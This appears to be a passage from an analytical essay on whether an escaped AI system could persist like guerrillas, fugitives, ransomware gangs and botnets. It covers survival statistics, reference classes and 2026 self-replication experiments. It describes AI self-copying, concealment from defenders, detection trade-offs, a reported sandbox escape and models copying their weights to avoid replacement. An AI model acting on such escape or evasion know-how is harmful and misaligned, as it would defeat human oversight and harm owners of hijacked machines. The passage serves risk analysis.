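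The Colombian army then acquired better surveillance, helicopters and guided bombs with several billion dollars of American aid, which made any large camp a target. Between 2008 and 2011 the military killed three of the FARC's most senior leaders. The guerrillas split into small groups, moved more often and relied increasingly on mines and ambushes. They survived in this form but did not capture another provincial capital. They also lost more than half their fighters, many through desertion, which must explain some of the change, so the case does not isolate the effect of hiding. But the change is what Shapiro's argument predicts, and dispersal probably made desertion easier.

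Some groups reduce the trade-off by relying on trust instead of supervision. The 'Ndrangheta can send a cousin to handle a cocaine shipment in another country and worry less about theft or betrayal than a gang of strangers would. But a family cannot hire whoever is best at the job. The police also know whose relatives to watch, and investigators found Messina Denaro through his family.

The ELN operates with less central control. Each of its eight regional forces has some independence in operations and money. Americas Quarterly notes that the group decides by consensus and has no defined headquarters, which makes it harder to negotiate with. The same features presumably make it harder to disable by capturing or killing its leaders. One part of the group broke away in May 2024 to seek a separate peace. Still, loose organization did not prevent a large operation by fighters who held territory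 and could retreat across a border. In January 2025 the ELN launched an offensive against FARC dissidents in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region on the border. EUAA's *Ejército de Liberación Nacional (ELN)* reports that the fighting displaced more than 56,000 people within two months.

### Hidden, out of reach or too costly to remove

Somebody can remain at large because their opponents can't find them, know where they are but can't get there, or could get there but decide against it. These situations call for different remedies, and a single case can move from one to another.

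Bin Laden was truly hidden. The United States killed him within nine months of identifying his house, by sending soldiers deep into a nuclear-armed country without telling its government. Messina Denaro was hidden too, though perhaps only from the state, since he shopped and drank coffee in a small town for years. In both cases investigators needed information, and more troops or larger bombs would have made no difference. They got the information because both men depended on other people.

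NATO could have arrested Karadžić in 1996, but its governments were unwilling to risk a fight. By the time they became more willing, he was hidden, and raids in Bosnia failed to find him. Because of the delay, they had to search for him for another decade.

In the 1990s, the FARC stayed at large mainly because the government could not reach it, and money later changed that. But even after the FARC had been greatly weakened, the government judged that negotiating peace would cost less than pursuing several thousand fighters through the jungle. In Calabria the obstacle is legal. The authorities can name many members of 'Ndrangheta families, but a democracy cannot lock people up for their family name and has to prove a crime against each of them.

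The ELN's shelter in Venezuela depended on politics, and events in 2026 have tested it. After American forces captured Maduro in January, ELN members reportedly kept a lower profile and moved toward the border. In August Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, began bombing the group's camps. *Colombia Air Raid on Rebel Camp Kills 8* (Silva, 2026) reported the fifth air strike of his term on 22 October.

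Then Venezuela attacked the ELN as well. InSight Crime's *Venezuela’s Airstrike on the ELN Tests 2 Decades of Chavista Tolerance* (2026) reported in early November that Delcy Rodríguez's government, under American pressure, had bombed an ELN camp, the country's first major attack on the group. The United States now has friendly governments on both sides of the border, which *Colombia y Venezuela, con apoyo de EE. UU., cercan al ELN* (Correal, 2026) called a rare opportunity. For two decades the ELN had survived in Venezuela because the government chose to tolerate it rather than because the group hid well, and that choice changed within a year.

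It is too early to say whether the ELN will shrink. In the same month, it was fighting a FARC dissident group for gold, tin and coltan mines in southern Venezuela, and at least 200 Indigenous families had fled the area. On 22 November, after five more guerrillas died, De la Espriella ordered the offensive to continue (Europa Press, *De la Espriella ordena mantener la ofensiva contra el ELN*, 2026). The ELN recovered from worse in 1973, but at that time it could retreat to a border.

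Opponents can also give up an effort they were once willing to make. The United States kept troops in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, partly to deny al-Qaeda a base, and their presence suppressed the group there without eradicating it. The troops withdrew in August 2021. A year later the United States could still kill Zawahiri in an air strike, but by the middle of 2026 al-Qaeda had a new training camp in the eastern province of Nuristan, and leaders of its South Asian branch in Kabul had reportedly received Afghan identity cards.

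## How often such actors survive, and which cases to count

Al-Qaeda, Conficker and LockBit are famous largely because they lasted. Few people write books about a botnet that police shut down within a month, or a militant group whose five members went to prison after their first bombing. Anyone who judges from the well-known cases will therefore overestimate how easy it is to persist, an error called survivorship bias. To avoid it, researchers need to list everyone who tried, including those who failed early, and count how many were left after one, five or ten years.

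Such a list exists for the tribunal that charged Karadžić. It indicted 161 people, and although a few of them stayed free for more than a decade, none was still at large by July 2011. Karadžić's thirteen years at large, taken alone, would make hiding from the tribunal look fairly easy, but across all 161 cases hiding worked only temporarily. The lists of militant groups, ransomware groups and botnets are longer but much less complete.

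### Militant groups

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND Corporation study, lists 648 groups, famous or not, that used terrorism at some time between 1968 and 2006.

| Position in 2006 | Groups | Share of all 648 |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 38% |
| Splintered, with members joining or founding other groups | 136 | 21% |
| Turned to nonviolent politics | 114 | 18% |
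| Broken up by police or intelligence agencies | 107 | 17% |
| Achieved their aims | 27 | 4% |
| Defeated by military force | 20 | 3% |

The percentages that other writers usually quote from Jones and Libicki's study leave out groups that were still active or had splintered, because the study asked what makes terrorism stop. Of the remaining 268 groups, 43% ended through politics, 40% through policing, 10% through victory and 7% through military force. For a question about containment, the full list of 648 groups is more useful. Police and armies together ended 127 of them, about one in five. Another 380, or 59%, were still active or had members who carried on elsewhere after a split.

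The 38% is not a survival rate, because some of the 244 active groups were only a year or two old and had hardly had time to fail. A fair comparison needs groups of about the same age. For instance, only 32% of religious groups had ended, compared with 62% of all groups, but religious groups were younger on average. When Jones and Libicki compared groups that started in the same period, the religious ones still survived more often.

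In 1992, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote in an encyclopedia that perhaps 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year, although no global list of such groups existed at the time. Dozens of later works repeated the estimate, and at least one inflated it to "well over 90 percent". In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (2017), the political scientist Brian Phillips checked the estimate against eight large data sets. The share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25% to 74%, with an average of 52%.

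Much of that range probably comes from how researchers compiled their lists. The three lists with the lowest failure rates, including Jones and Libicki's, have about 600 groups each, and the three with the highest have more than 2,000. The short lists probably miss small groups that carried out one attack and vanished, while the long ones may include aliases or cells of larger groups. An alias used once looks like a short-lived group. Without the three short lists, the average rises to 68%, which is still well below Rapoport's figure.

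The disagreement grows over longer periods. Phillips found that, among groups that survived their first year, 35% on one list and 78% on another were gone before their tenth. Combined with the first-year rates, this means roughly 48 of every 100 groups on the first list reached their tenth year, compared with 6 on the second. Both lists are supposed to cover the whole world from 1970 to 2007.

### Ransomware names and botnets

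Ransomware groups appear to last a year or two. Whelan, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups*, traced the groups behind 865 attacks in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand from 2020 to 2022. The median career was 1.36 years, or 1.76 for the most active groups. The study covered only three years, so it could not have recorded a longer career. IBM's security division found a similar average of 17 months, according to TechRadar's *The average ransomware group only lives for two years*.

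More recent names seem to disappear faster. The security company Black Kite found a median lifespan of 4.9 months for groups that first appeared between April and September 2025, compared with 12.8 months for those from the same months of 2024. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* (2026) also counted 61 new groups in the year to March 2026, while the five largest accounted for 43.6% of all victims.

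All of these figures describe names, and criminals change names for many reasons. Whelan and colleagues acknowledge that renaming affected their results. They list LockBit, LockBit 2.0 and LockBit 3.0 as three groups, so an organization that has existed since 2019 appears in their data as three short-lived ones. Together the three accounted for 129 attacks, almost as many as the 141 by Conti, the most active group.

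Counting programs instead of groups makes lifespans look even shorter. The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by 300 million in 2022* reports Chainalysis's estimates that the average ransomware program remained active for 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022. But Chainalysis linked the short lifespans to attackers using several programs to hide their activity, so when a program goes inactive, the affiliates who used it may have switched to another.

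Counting groups by name can make them seem much shorter-lived than they are. After a takedown in 2015 ended Dyre, a program that stole from bank accounts, the remaining members of the group behind it moved to TrickBot. *Money Over Morals* describes close ties between TrickBot and Conti, and treats Conti as the successor to an earlier ransomware group called Ryuk. Former members of Conti later ran Royal, which changed its name to BlackSuit, as American agencies confirmed in August 2024 (GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Ransomware Report August 2024*). These six names, most of them used only briefly, can be counted as a single lineage that lasted at least nine years, though probably few individuals stayed for all of it.

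Ransom payments can help connect the names, but they don't show how many separate organizations there are. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) compared the payment addresses of many ransomware programs and found that most programs overlapped heavily with others. Some overlaps matched known name changes, but others could come from affiliates who work for more than one group. Newcomers also sometimes adopt a famous name after the original group has dissolved, which can make that group seem to have survived.

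There seems to be no comparable list of every botnet ever started, but researchers have measured parts of botnets. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) followed individual infections in two botnets of routers and similar devices. The median infection lasted 5.55 hours in Hajime and 7.32 hours in Mozi, but the means were 96.7 and 41.13 hours, so a minority of infections must have lasted much longer than the rest. Devices in both botnets sometimes change their identifiers, which makes some infections look shorter than they were. Mozi's network still kept going for more than two years after it lost its operators. A botnet can last for years even if the typical infection lasts only hours, as long as new infections keep replacing the lost ones.

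Command servers are hard to count because they often don't answer when tested, even while running. *BotScan* (2026) tested servers belonging to Mirai, Mozi and two other botnet families every two days for 20 days, and the median server answered only one time in ten. If each test independently has that chance of an answer, a researcher who tries ten times will get no reply from 35% of the running servers. A study that assumes unresponsive servers are dead will therefore report lifespans that are too short.

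### Fragile and durable groups

About half of militant groups fail in their first year, and about half of the rest fail over the next nine. The failure rate therefore falls from about 52% in the first year to an average of about 7% a year afterward, a drop that a single average would not show. Some groups presumably learn from experience, but the rate would fall even if none improved, as long as some were sturdier from the start, because the fragile groups would fail first and leave the sturdier ones.

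A made-up example compares two populations of 100 groups. In the first, opponents remove half of the remaining groups each year, and every group is equally likely to survive. In the second, 90 groups are fragile, with a 40% chance of surviving any given year, and 10 are durable, with a 95% chance.

| Years elapsed | Identical groups left | Fragile groups left | Durable groups left | Mixed population, total |
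|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 36 | 9.5 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

After one year, slightly fewer groups survive in the mixed population than in the identical one, so first-year survival rates can't be used to tell how many groups are durable. After five years, about 3 groups remain in the identical population and about 9 in the mixed one, nearly all of them durable. Someone who began studying the mixed population in the fifth year would conclude that such groups are extremely hard to remove. That would be true of the survivors but badly wrong about the original hundred, most of which had a 60% chance of failing within a year.

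The first premise of the reassuring argument, that such actors have persisted for years, is therefore compatible with a high failure rate. The second premise, that an AI system could persist too, depends on which kind of group the AI would resemble. With the rates in the example, a fragile system has a 1% chance of lasting five years and a durable one has a 77% chance. Someone who thinks an escaped AI has a 10% chance of being the durable kind should put its chance of lasting five years at about 9%. Raising that 10% to 50% raises the estimate to 39%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the AI is to be the durable kind.

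A group's survival is also evidence that it is durable. In the mixed population, only 10% of groups are durable at the start, but they make up 21% of the survivors after one year and 60% after three. So the longer defenders fail to remove an escaped AI, the more pessimistic they should become about removing it, even if the AI hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to software, though the relevant period might be weeks instead of years.

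### Many attempts

Even if each escaped AI system would probably fail, one may succeed if there are enough attempts. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has a 3% chance of lasting. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one lasts. That chance is roughly 50% with 23 attempts and 84% with 61, the number of new ransomware groups that Black Kite counted in a year. A type of crime can therefore be practically permanent even though nearly everyone who takes it up fails.

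The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing how one turned out would not change the estimate for any other. This would be a poor assumption for 100 copies of the same AI model. They would tend to choose similar hiding places and make similar mistakes, so a method that found one would probably find many of the others.

Suppose there is an even chance that defenders have a method that works against every copy, and that if they don't, each copy has a 6% chance of lasting. Each copy's overall chance is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 lasts falls from 95% to about 50%. In the extreme case, in which either all the copies last or none do, it is 3%. The average number of survivors is three in every version. Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely for the defenders, but it also means that more copies survive when they fail,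 including all 100 in the extreme case.

One escape attempt can change the odds for later, unrelated attempts by prompting stronger defenses. After a first serious escape, companies that rent out computing power might check their customers more carefully, and governments might fund a permanent team to hunt for rogue systems. If the chance of survival started at 3% and fell by a tenth with each attempt, 100 attempts would have only about a 26% chance of producing a survivor, compared with 95% if the chance per attempt stayed at 3%. But the attackers may learn too. Mirai's published code made later botnets easier to build, and a successful method of escape could spread in the same way. The chance per attempt would then rise, and the 95% would be too low.

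The number of attempts also depends partly on what counts as one. An AI system that starts 100 copies in an afternoon has arguably made one attempt. But 100 escapes by different developers' models, months apart and on different kinds of hardware, would be closer to 100 separate attempts.

### The choice of reference class

The estimates so far depend on which past cases they include. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn illustrated it in the nineteenth century. In his example, nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there become healthier. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so both statistics apply to him, but they support opposite advice about whether he should move.

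Many philosophers considered the reference class problem a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional. There is a probability that Smith will benefit given that Smith is English, and another given that Smith has tuberculosis, but no unconditional probability that Smith will benefit. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question of which probability to act on. There are at least four candidate reference classes for an escaped AI.

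**Amateur malware** probably has the worst survival record, but nobody knows how bad it is, because most failures leave no trace. The security company Fortinet counted more than 10,000 ransomware variants in the first half of 2022, while Whelan and colleagues recorded attacks by only 42 groups in the whole year. The two counts are not comparable, since one group can produce many variants and the study covered only four countries, but the gap suggests that statistics on groups may leave out many failures. This class would be a suitable comparison for an AI system that escaped more or less by accident and had no income or plan.

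Professional criminal groups last longer than amateurs, a year or two under one name and sometimes a decade through successor groups. Their failures are also better documented, because ransomware groups have to advertise their attacks. But lists of these groups include only those that have already attacked somebody successfully, so survival rates based on the lists are higher than the rate for groups just starting out.

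State-backed hackers seem to last the longest. *The Surprisingly Short Life of a Ransomware Threat Group* remarks that, unlike criminals, they seem able to stay active for many years. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but there are clear examples. In 2018 the United States charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party, and their service's hackers were still attacking Western targets years later. State-backed hackers have salaries, and no police force at home is trying to stop them. Survivorship bias is probably severe here too, since security companies tend to name a group only after seeing it several times. These groups would be an appropriate comparison for an AI system that a government chose to protect.

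Invasive species spread by copying themselves and have no employers or customers. Ecologists long used a rule of thumb that about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest, or about one in a thousand overall. Like Rapoport's 90%, the rule held up poorly when researchers collected more data, and success rates for birds and mammals turned out to be much higher. Ecologists also found that a species is more likely to establish itself if people release it more often and in larger numbers, as we would expect if each release gives it another chance.

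So persistence looks almost impossible or almost certain, depending on the class. An analyst who already has an opinion about AI can easily pick a class that supports it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class for this question would be AI systems that escaped and tried to keep running without human help, but there are far too few of these to yield a rate. Any usable class will therefore be broader and will include cases that differ from an AI in ways that may matter.

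Whether a difference between groups matters is partly an empirical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Jones and Libicki tested several characteristics that experts had expected to determine how long a terrorist group lasts, including its ideology, the breadth of its goals, and the wealth and political system of the country where it operated. None explained more than 4% of the variation on its own. A group's peak size explained 32%, and adding all the other characteristics raised the total only to 34%. Even the result for size may be misleading, because a group that lasts longer has more time to recruit. Size at the end of the first year would be a better predictor to test, since it is measured before the outcome.

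A good basis for choosing a class would therefore be a trait that the AI system is known to have and that separated survivors from failures in past cases. Past groups should have had the trait beforehand, not gained it by surviving. A protector, a source of income or the ability to restore a lost command channel might qualify, but each needs checking against botnets and gangs that had it and failed anyway. The analyst should also choose the class before looking up its survival rate.

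If several classes remain defensible after that, the estimate should be a range, with the condition for each end stated. An analyst could say that an escaped system would probably be gone within months if it had to survive like amateur malware, but could last for years if it had the support that state-backed hackers have.

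## Whether an AI system could persist in the same way

The right reference class for an escaped AI depends on what it can do without human help, which researchers can partly test. To persist on its own, it would have to get onto other people's machines, start a working copy there and have that copy do the same. It would also have to keep running while people tried to remove it. Three teams tested the copying in 2026, but hardly anyone has tested whether an AI could survive attempts to remove it, which is the subject of the reassuring argument's second premise.

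### Two earlier verdicts

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They divided self-replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, getting the copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running for long periods. Five leading models attempted 86 tasks. They succeeded at many components of self-replication but struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

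Eight models completed 26 of 40 tests in *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark that counts even copying a file within one machine as basic replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, expressed a similar level of concern to *RepliBench*. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, though they were getting better at working unsupervised.

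### Three experiments on copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. The researchers put an AI agent on one machine and a badly protected web application on another. They gave the agent a single instruction, to break into the second machine and install a working copy of the model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

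The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one data-center chip. It succeeded in 16 (33%) of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. A larger Qwen model scored 19% and refused in well over half of its runs. Closed models improved quickly. Claude Opus rose from 6% with the May 2025 version to 81% with the February 2026 version, and GPT rose from zero in August 2025 to 33% in March 2026. The closed models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

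The main difficulty came after breaking in. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but the helper agent it started went on to find the model's files in only 26%.

Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself in a chain from a machine in Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with one initial instruction and no human help. But in repeated tests with the larger Qwen, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where the targets had different flaws. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce another. That failure rate would hardly matter to a program that could try thousands of machines unnoticed, but defenders look for failed break-ins.

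The Palisade tests were easy in several respects. Each target had one simple flaw and no additional defenses, the researchers had set the address of the next machine in advance, and every machine in the chain had a chip built for AI.

Earlier computer worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws was enough to interrupt them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that works out an attack for each machine it encounters. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices, and left it alone for a week each time. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and installed itself on 20 of them, or 62% of the network. Counting the machine it started from, the number of machines running the worm doubled a little over four times in a week, or about once every day and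 a half. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

Guan and colleagues had planted common weaknesses in the machines and written elaborate software to supply the hacking knowledge that a model small enough to run on one chip lacks. But they made the worm's task harder in one respect, by leaving out anything that would help it hide.

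In their October study, Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI could run without data-center chips. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it among the 15 boxes. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which is about half an hour for a page of text.

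Their other main experiment tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that only one open-weight model completed all the steps. This was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026; roughly, "The Claude team is at it again").

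Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because none of the eight machines required a login, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on those devices.

Smaller models did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their summary of the position: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

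| | Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI doing the work ran | Data-center chips | One chip at first, then chips in infected machines | A separate server |
| What it installed | Itself, or Qwen in the case of closed models | Itself, with the model only where the hardware allowed | A smaller model |
| Access to the targets | One simple flaw in each | Common weaknesses planted in advance | Open, with no login |
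| Main result | 33% of runs for the best open-weight model, 81% for the best closed one | 62% of 33 machines in a week | All eight machines in four of five trials |

These results contradict much of what Black and colleagues concluded. Models, including some small enough to run on one chip, can now complete every step from break-in to working copy. Guan and colleagues list *RepliBench* among the studies that had dismissed such small models. The finding about lasting copies still stands, because the worm ran for only a week at a time and Palisade's chain for less than three hours, and both experiments measured success by the number of copies made rather than how long they lasted.

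The February conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report* is harder to judge. AI systems now clearly have some of the capabilities the report found they lacked. But it defined loss of control by how hard control would be to regain, and none of these experiments tested that.

AI developers now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic stopped treating it as a trigger for stricter safeguards in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

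### The objections

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines were deliberately left open. In Kurtzer's view, the work showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

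This objection is right on all three counts about the eight-machine test. A large model on a server that installs a small model on other machines has not copied itself. But the objection applies much less to the two earlier studies, in which the AI broke in and installed the same model that was doing the work. Those studies needed better hardware, and nobody has yet combined a real break-in, a self-copying model and cheap devices in one experiment.

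The complaint about agency applies to all three studies, since every system was following instructions to spread. There is some evidence that models will try to copy themselves without such instructions. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so when under pressure to keep a service running, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. But who decided that a system should spread matters less for its persistence, since Mirai's creators also told it to spread and a criminal can give an AI the same instruction.

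Ciaran Martin's charge of vendor exaggeration is aimed at Anthropic, which sells AI models and had been warning about AI botnets for a month. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto researchers who led the worm study sell models, and their results are in some ways the stronger ones. (Palisade exists to draw attention to dangerous AI, so it is not a disinterested party either.)

Two incidents outside these experiments remove some of the doubt about whether AI can hack, at least for the best closed models. Air and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real flaws by itself and escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test system, though it did not copy itself anywhere. In the other, agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Sabin notes that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test, so the break-in shows what the models can do rather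 than what they would do in ordinary use.

An escaped system could not easily take that skill with it. According to Nolan, models as large as Mythos or OpenAI's Astra have to run in data centers, which makes it easier for their developers to shut them down. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Gemma 4, so even a stolen copy would need a data center.

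### The computing leash

Rob T. Lee's remark about a leash rests on a comparison between botnets and AI agents. Hijacked devices cost a botnet's operator very little to keep, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. A company that owns the model can monitor it and cut it off. If the model is open-weight, the attackers have to pay for the computing, Lee told Sabin.

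The second part assumes that attackers pay for computing. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on the chips of infected machines, and machines without a suitable chip sent their queries to those that had one. Each new infection therefore cost the attacker nothing. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on stolen computing has no bill to pay and no account that a provider could close.

Small devices would still severely limit an AI's speed and ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a replicator on television boxes would probably need a day or more to make each copy. A network the size of Kimwolf, with more than two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. One H100 therefore has about as much computing power as 50,000 boxes, and a server with eight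 has as much as 400,000. Palisade's chain, which ran on chips of this class, needed less than an hour for each copy.

Even those figures may overstate how well such boxes would perform in a botnet. Zhou and Freeman's 15 boxes were on the same local network, but a botnet's boxes would mostly be in different homes, so messages between them would take longer. Each box held only part of the model, so the group would stop if one were unplugged and no other box held the same part. If each box were independently available 95% of the time, all 15 would be available together only 46% of the time (0.95^15).

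An AI system could instead use a model small enough to run on one device. Saxton ran a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that controls some home lighting, and gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A model with that level of ability could carry out fixed steps, as ordinary malware does, but it would not repair a lost command channel.

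An escaped AI would therefore face a trade-off between computing power and concealment, similar to the one Shapiro describes for underground groups. Data-center servers would let it work fast and well, but their owners pay for every hour of computing and are likely to notice when someone else is using it. An AI spread across cheap television boxes could barely reason, but it would be harder to notice, since the owners of boxes infected with BADBOX 2.0 rarely checked them.

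Home computers with powerful graphics chips fall between the devices in Kimwolf and data-center chips, and they may be the more important target. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 14 GB, which fits in the memory of the best gaming chips. Criminals have for years mined cryptocurrency on strangers' graphics chips, often without the owners' knowledge. The comparison between Kimwolf and 40 data-center chips leaves out these home computers, so it may understate how much computing power a replicator could gather.

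### Agents that rent their model

The agents in *Personality self-replicators*, such as OpenClaw, don't need hardware that can run a model, because they copy only a few text files and rent the model. Those files would fit in an email, and the agent can use a far better model than any that runs on hijacked television boxes.

The company that supplies an agent's model can close the agent's account, which immediately stops every copy using that account, wherever it is running. No police force has ever had a comparable way to stop a botnet. But the provider must first recognize the agent among millions of customers, and the agent could hold many accounts or use stolen ones. An agent whose files work with any model could also switch to an open-weight model, as human attackers did in a number of cases after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence.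 Many companies rent out open-weight models, so all of them would have to cooperate to cut such an agent off completely.

The essay compares these agents to computer viruses, both in the harm they might do and in how hard they would be to shut down. It does not present them as a likely threat to human existence. The claim about shutting them down seems too strong for agents that depend on the few best models, but it becomes more plausible each time a model good enough for the purpose becomes free to download.

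### How an escaped AI would differ from criminals

An AI's clearest advantage would be that it can be copied. When LockBit lost its experienced affiliates, it had to sell entry to beginners and earned very little from them. An AI's hundredth copy has the same skills as the first, so a network that lost nine-tenths of its copies would lose computing power but no expertise. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment suggest that later copies can even be better than earlier ones.

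An AI has no fear of arrest, but this matters less than one might expect. Fear of prison did not stop the people behind Kimwolf or LockBit, and most of the groups that ended did so while their leaders were still free. Without that fear, though, an AI would never retire or trade information for a lighter sentence. Defenders who seize one copy do have the whole system. Unlike the detectives who tracked bin Laden's courier, they can run their target thousands of times on a closed network and watch what it does in each situation.

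What defenders learn from one copy of an AI would apply to the others, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A decoy that fools one copy should fool most of them. This advantage is less decisive than a patch was against older worms, because an AI that fails with one method can try another. It would shrink if the copies changed their own instructions or switched to different models.

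The size of AI models also helps defenders. Mirai's program takes up well under a megabyte, while a compressed model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB. Sending that model over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes about an hour and a half. Television boxes download a lot of video, but they seldom upload gigabytes to unfamiliar machines. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect such transfers, and that Anthropic's researchers suggested quarantining infected customers. An AI could partly avoid detection by downloading the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine, as some of the agents in Palisade's tests did although nobody had suggested it. The download would look like ordinary traffic, but Hugging Face would have a chance to notice and block it.

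An escaped AI's greatest disadvantage would probably be its lack of human protectors. Provenzano and Messina Denaro had relatives and associates, the ELN had the Venezuelan government, and ransomware groups have Russia's tolerance. An AI that escaped on its own would start with nobody who wanted it to survive. It would not need food or the medical treatment that led police to Messina Denaro, but somebody would have to tolerate its presence on every machine it used. It might later find protectors, such as criminals who kept it running because it earned them money, or a government that left it alone as long as it harmed only rivals. With such help, its chances of persisting would be closer to those of state-backed hackers than to those of amateurs.

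### How soon anyone would notice

In September 2026 Axios reported on OpenAI agents that had been using a German wiki. Nobody had noticed them at the time. The incident indicates that AI agents can use an ordinary public website for their own purposes without attracting attention, much as the malicious packages on RubyGems sat in public for months before anyone connected them with AI. It does not show that rogue agents are hard to remove, because nobody was trying to remove these agents, and they may have had no defense against an administrator who blocked them.

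Delay of this kind gives a replicator time to spread. If it doubles every three days, defenders who notice it a month late have about a thousand times as many machines to clean. A slow replicator on television boxes might go unnoticed for longer than a fast one on servers, because the boxes' owners have less reason to check them.

### How hard states would try

Most botnets survived against opponents who did not try very hard. The method that ended Sality had been public for thirteen years before anyone used it on that botnet, and internet providers did little about Conficker once it stopped receiving commands. Governments that believed an escaped AI was dangerous would surely do more.

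In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered three extreme responses to an AI that had already spread around the world. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below. They could shut down the internet worldwide. Or they could release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer concluded that the existing technical tools might not be effective.

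An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's computers would also destroy hospitals' computers and much of the power grid, and would probably miss some copies of the AI. Shutting down the internet would need the cooperation of rival governments. It would stop the AI from spreading but leave existing copies running, and the people trying to find them would lose their own means of communication. A program designed to hunt an AI across the world's networks could itself get out of control.

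Governments would consider such measures only if they expected something worse, and an AI slowly copying itself between kitchen appliances would not persuade them. Milder measures matter more for premise 2. Internet providers could disconnect infected homes until someone unplugged the device, companies that rent out powerful chips could check who is using them, and governments could order manufacturers to replace insecure television boxes. Nobody took steps like these against Conficker on any scale, so the botnet record reflects halfhearted opposition and is a poor guide to how long software would survive a serious campaign.

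A replicator of the kind Zhou and Freeman expect could probably last for years against opposition like that. Conficker did so with no operator and no ability to adapt. But governments and internet providers working together would probably find a network of television boxes that has to send gigabytes to each new member easier to suppress than Kimwolf. The AI's prospects would improve greatly if it reached better hardware before the campaign against it began, or found somebody willing to shelter it.

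## How much harm these actors have done, and what limited it

An AI system that survived for years on strangers' television boxes might be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what it did. The third premise of the reassuring argument is that persistence alone has not let botnets, criminals or fugitives cause a catastrophe. Testing that premise requires figures for the harm they have done and a definition of "catastrophe". It also matters why they did no more harm, because some of what limited them might not limit an AI.

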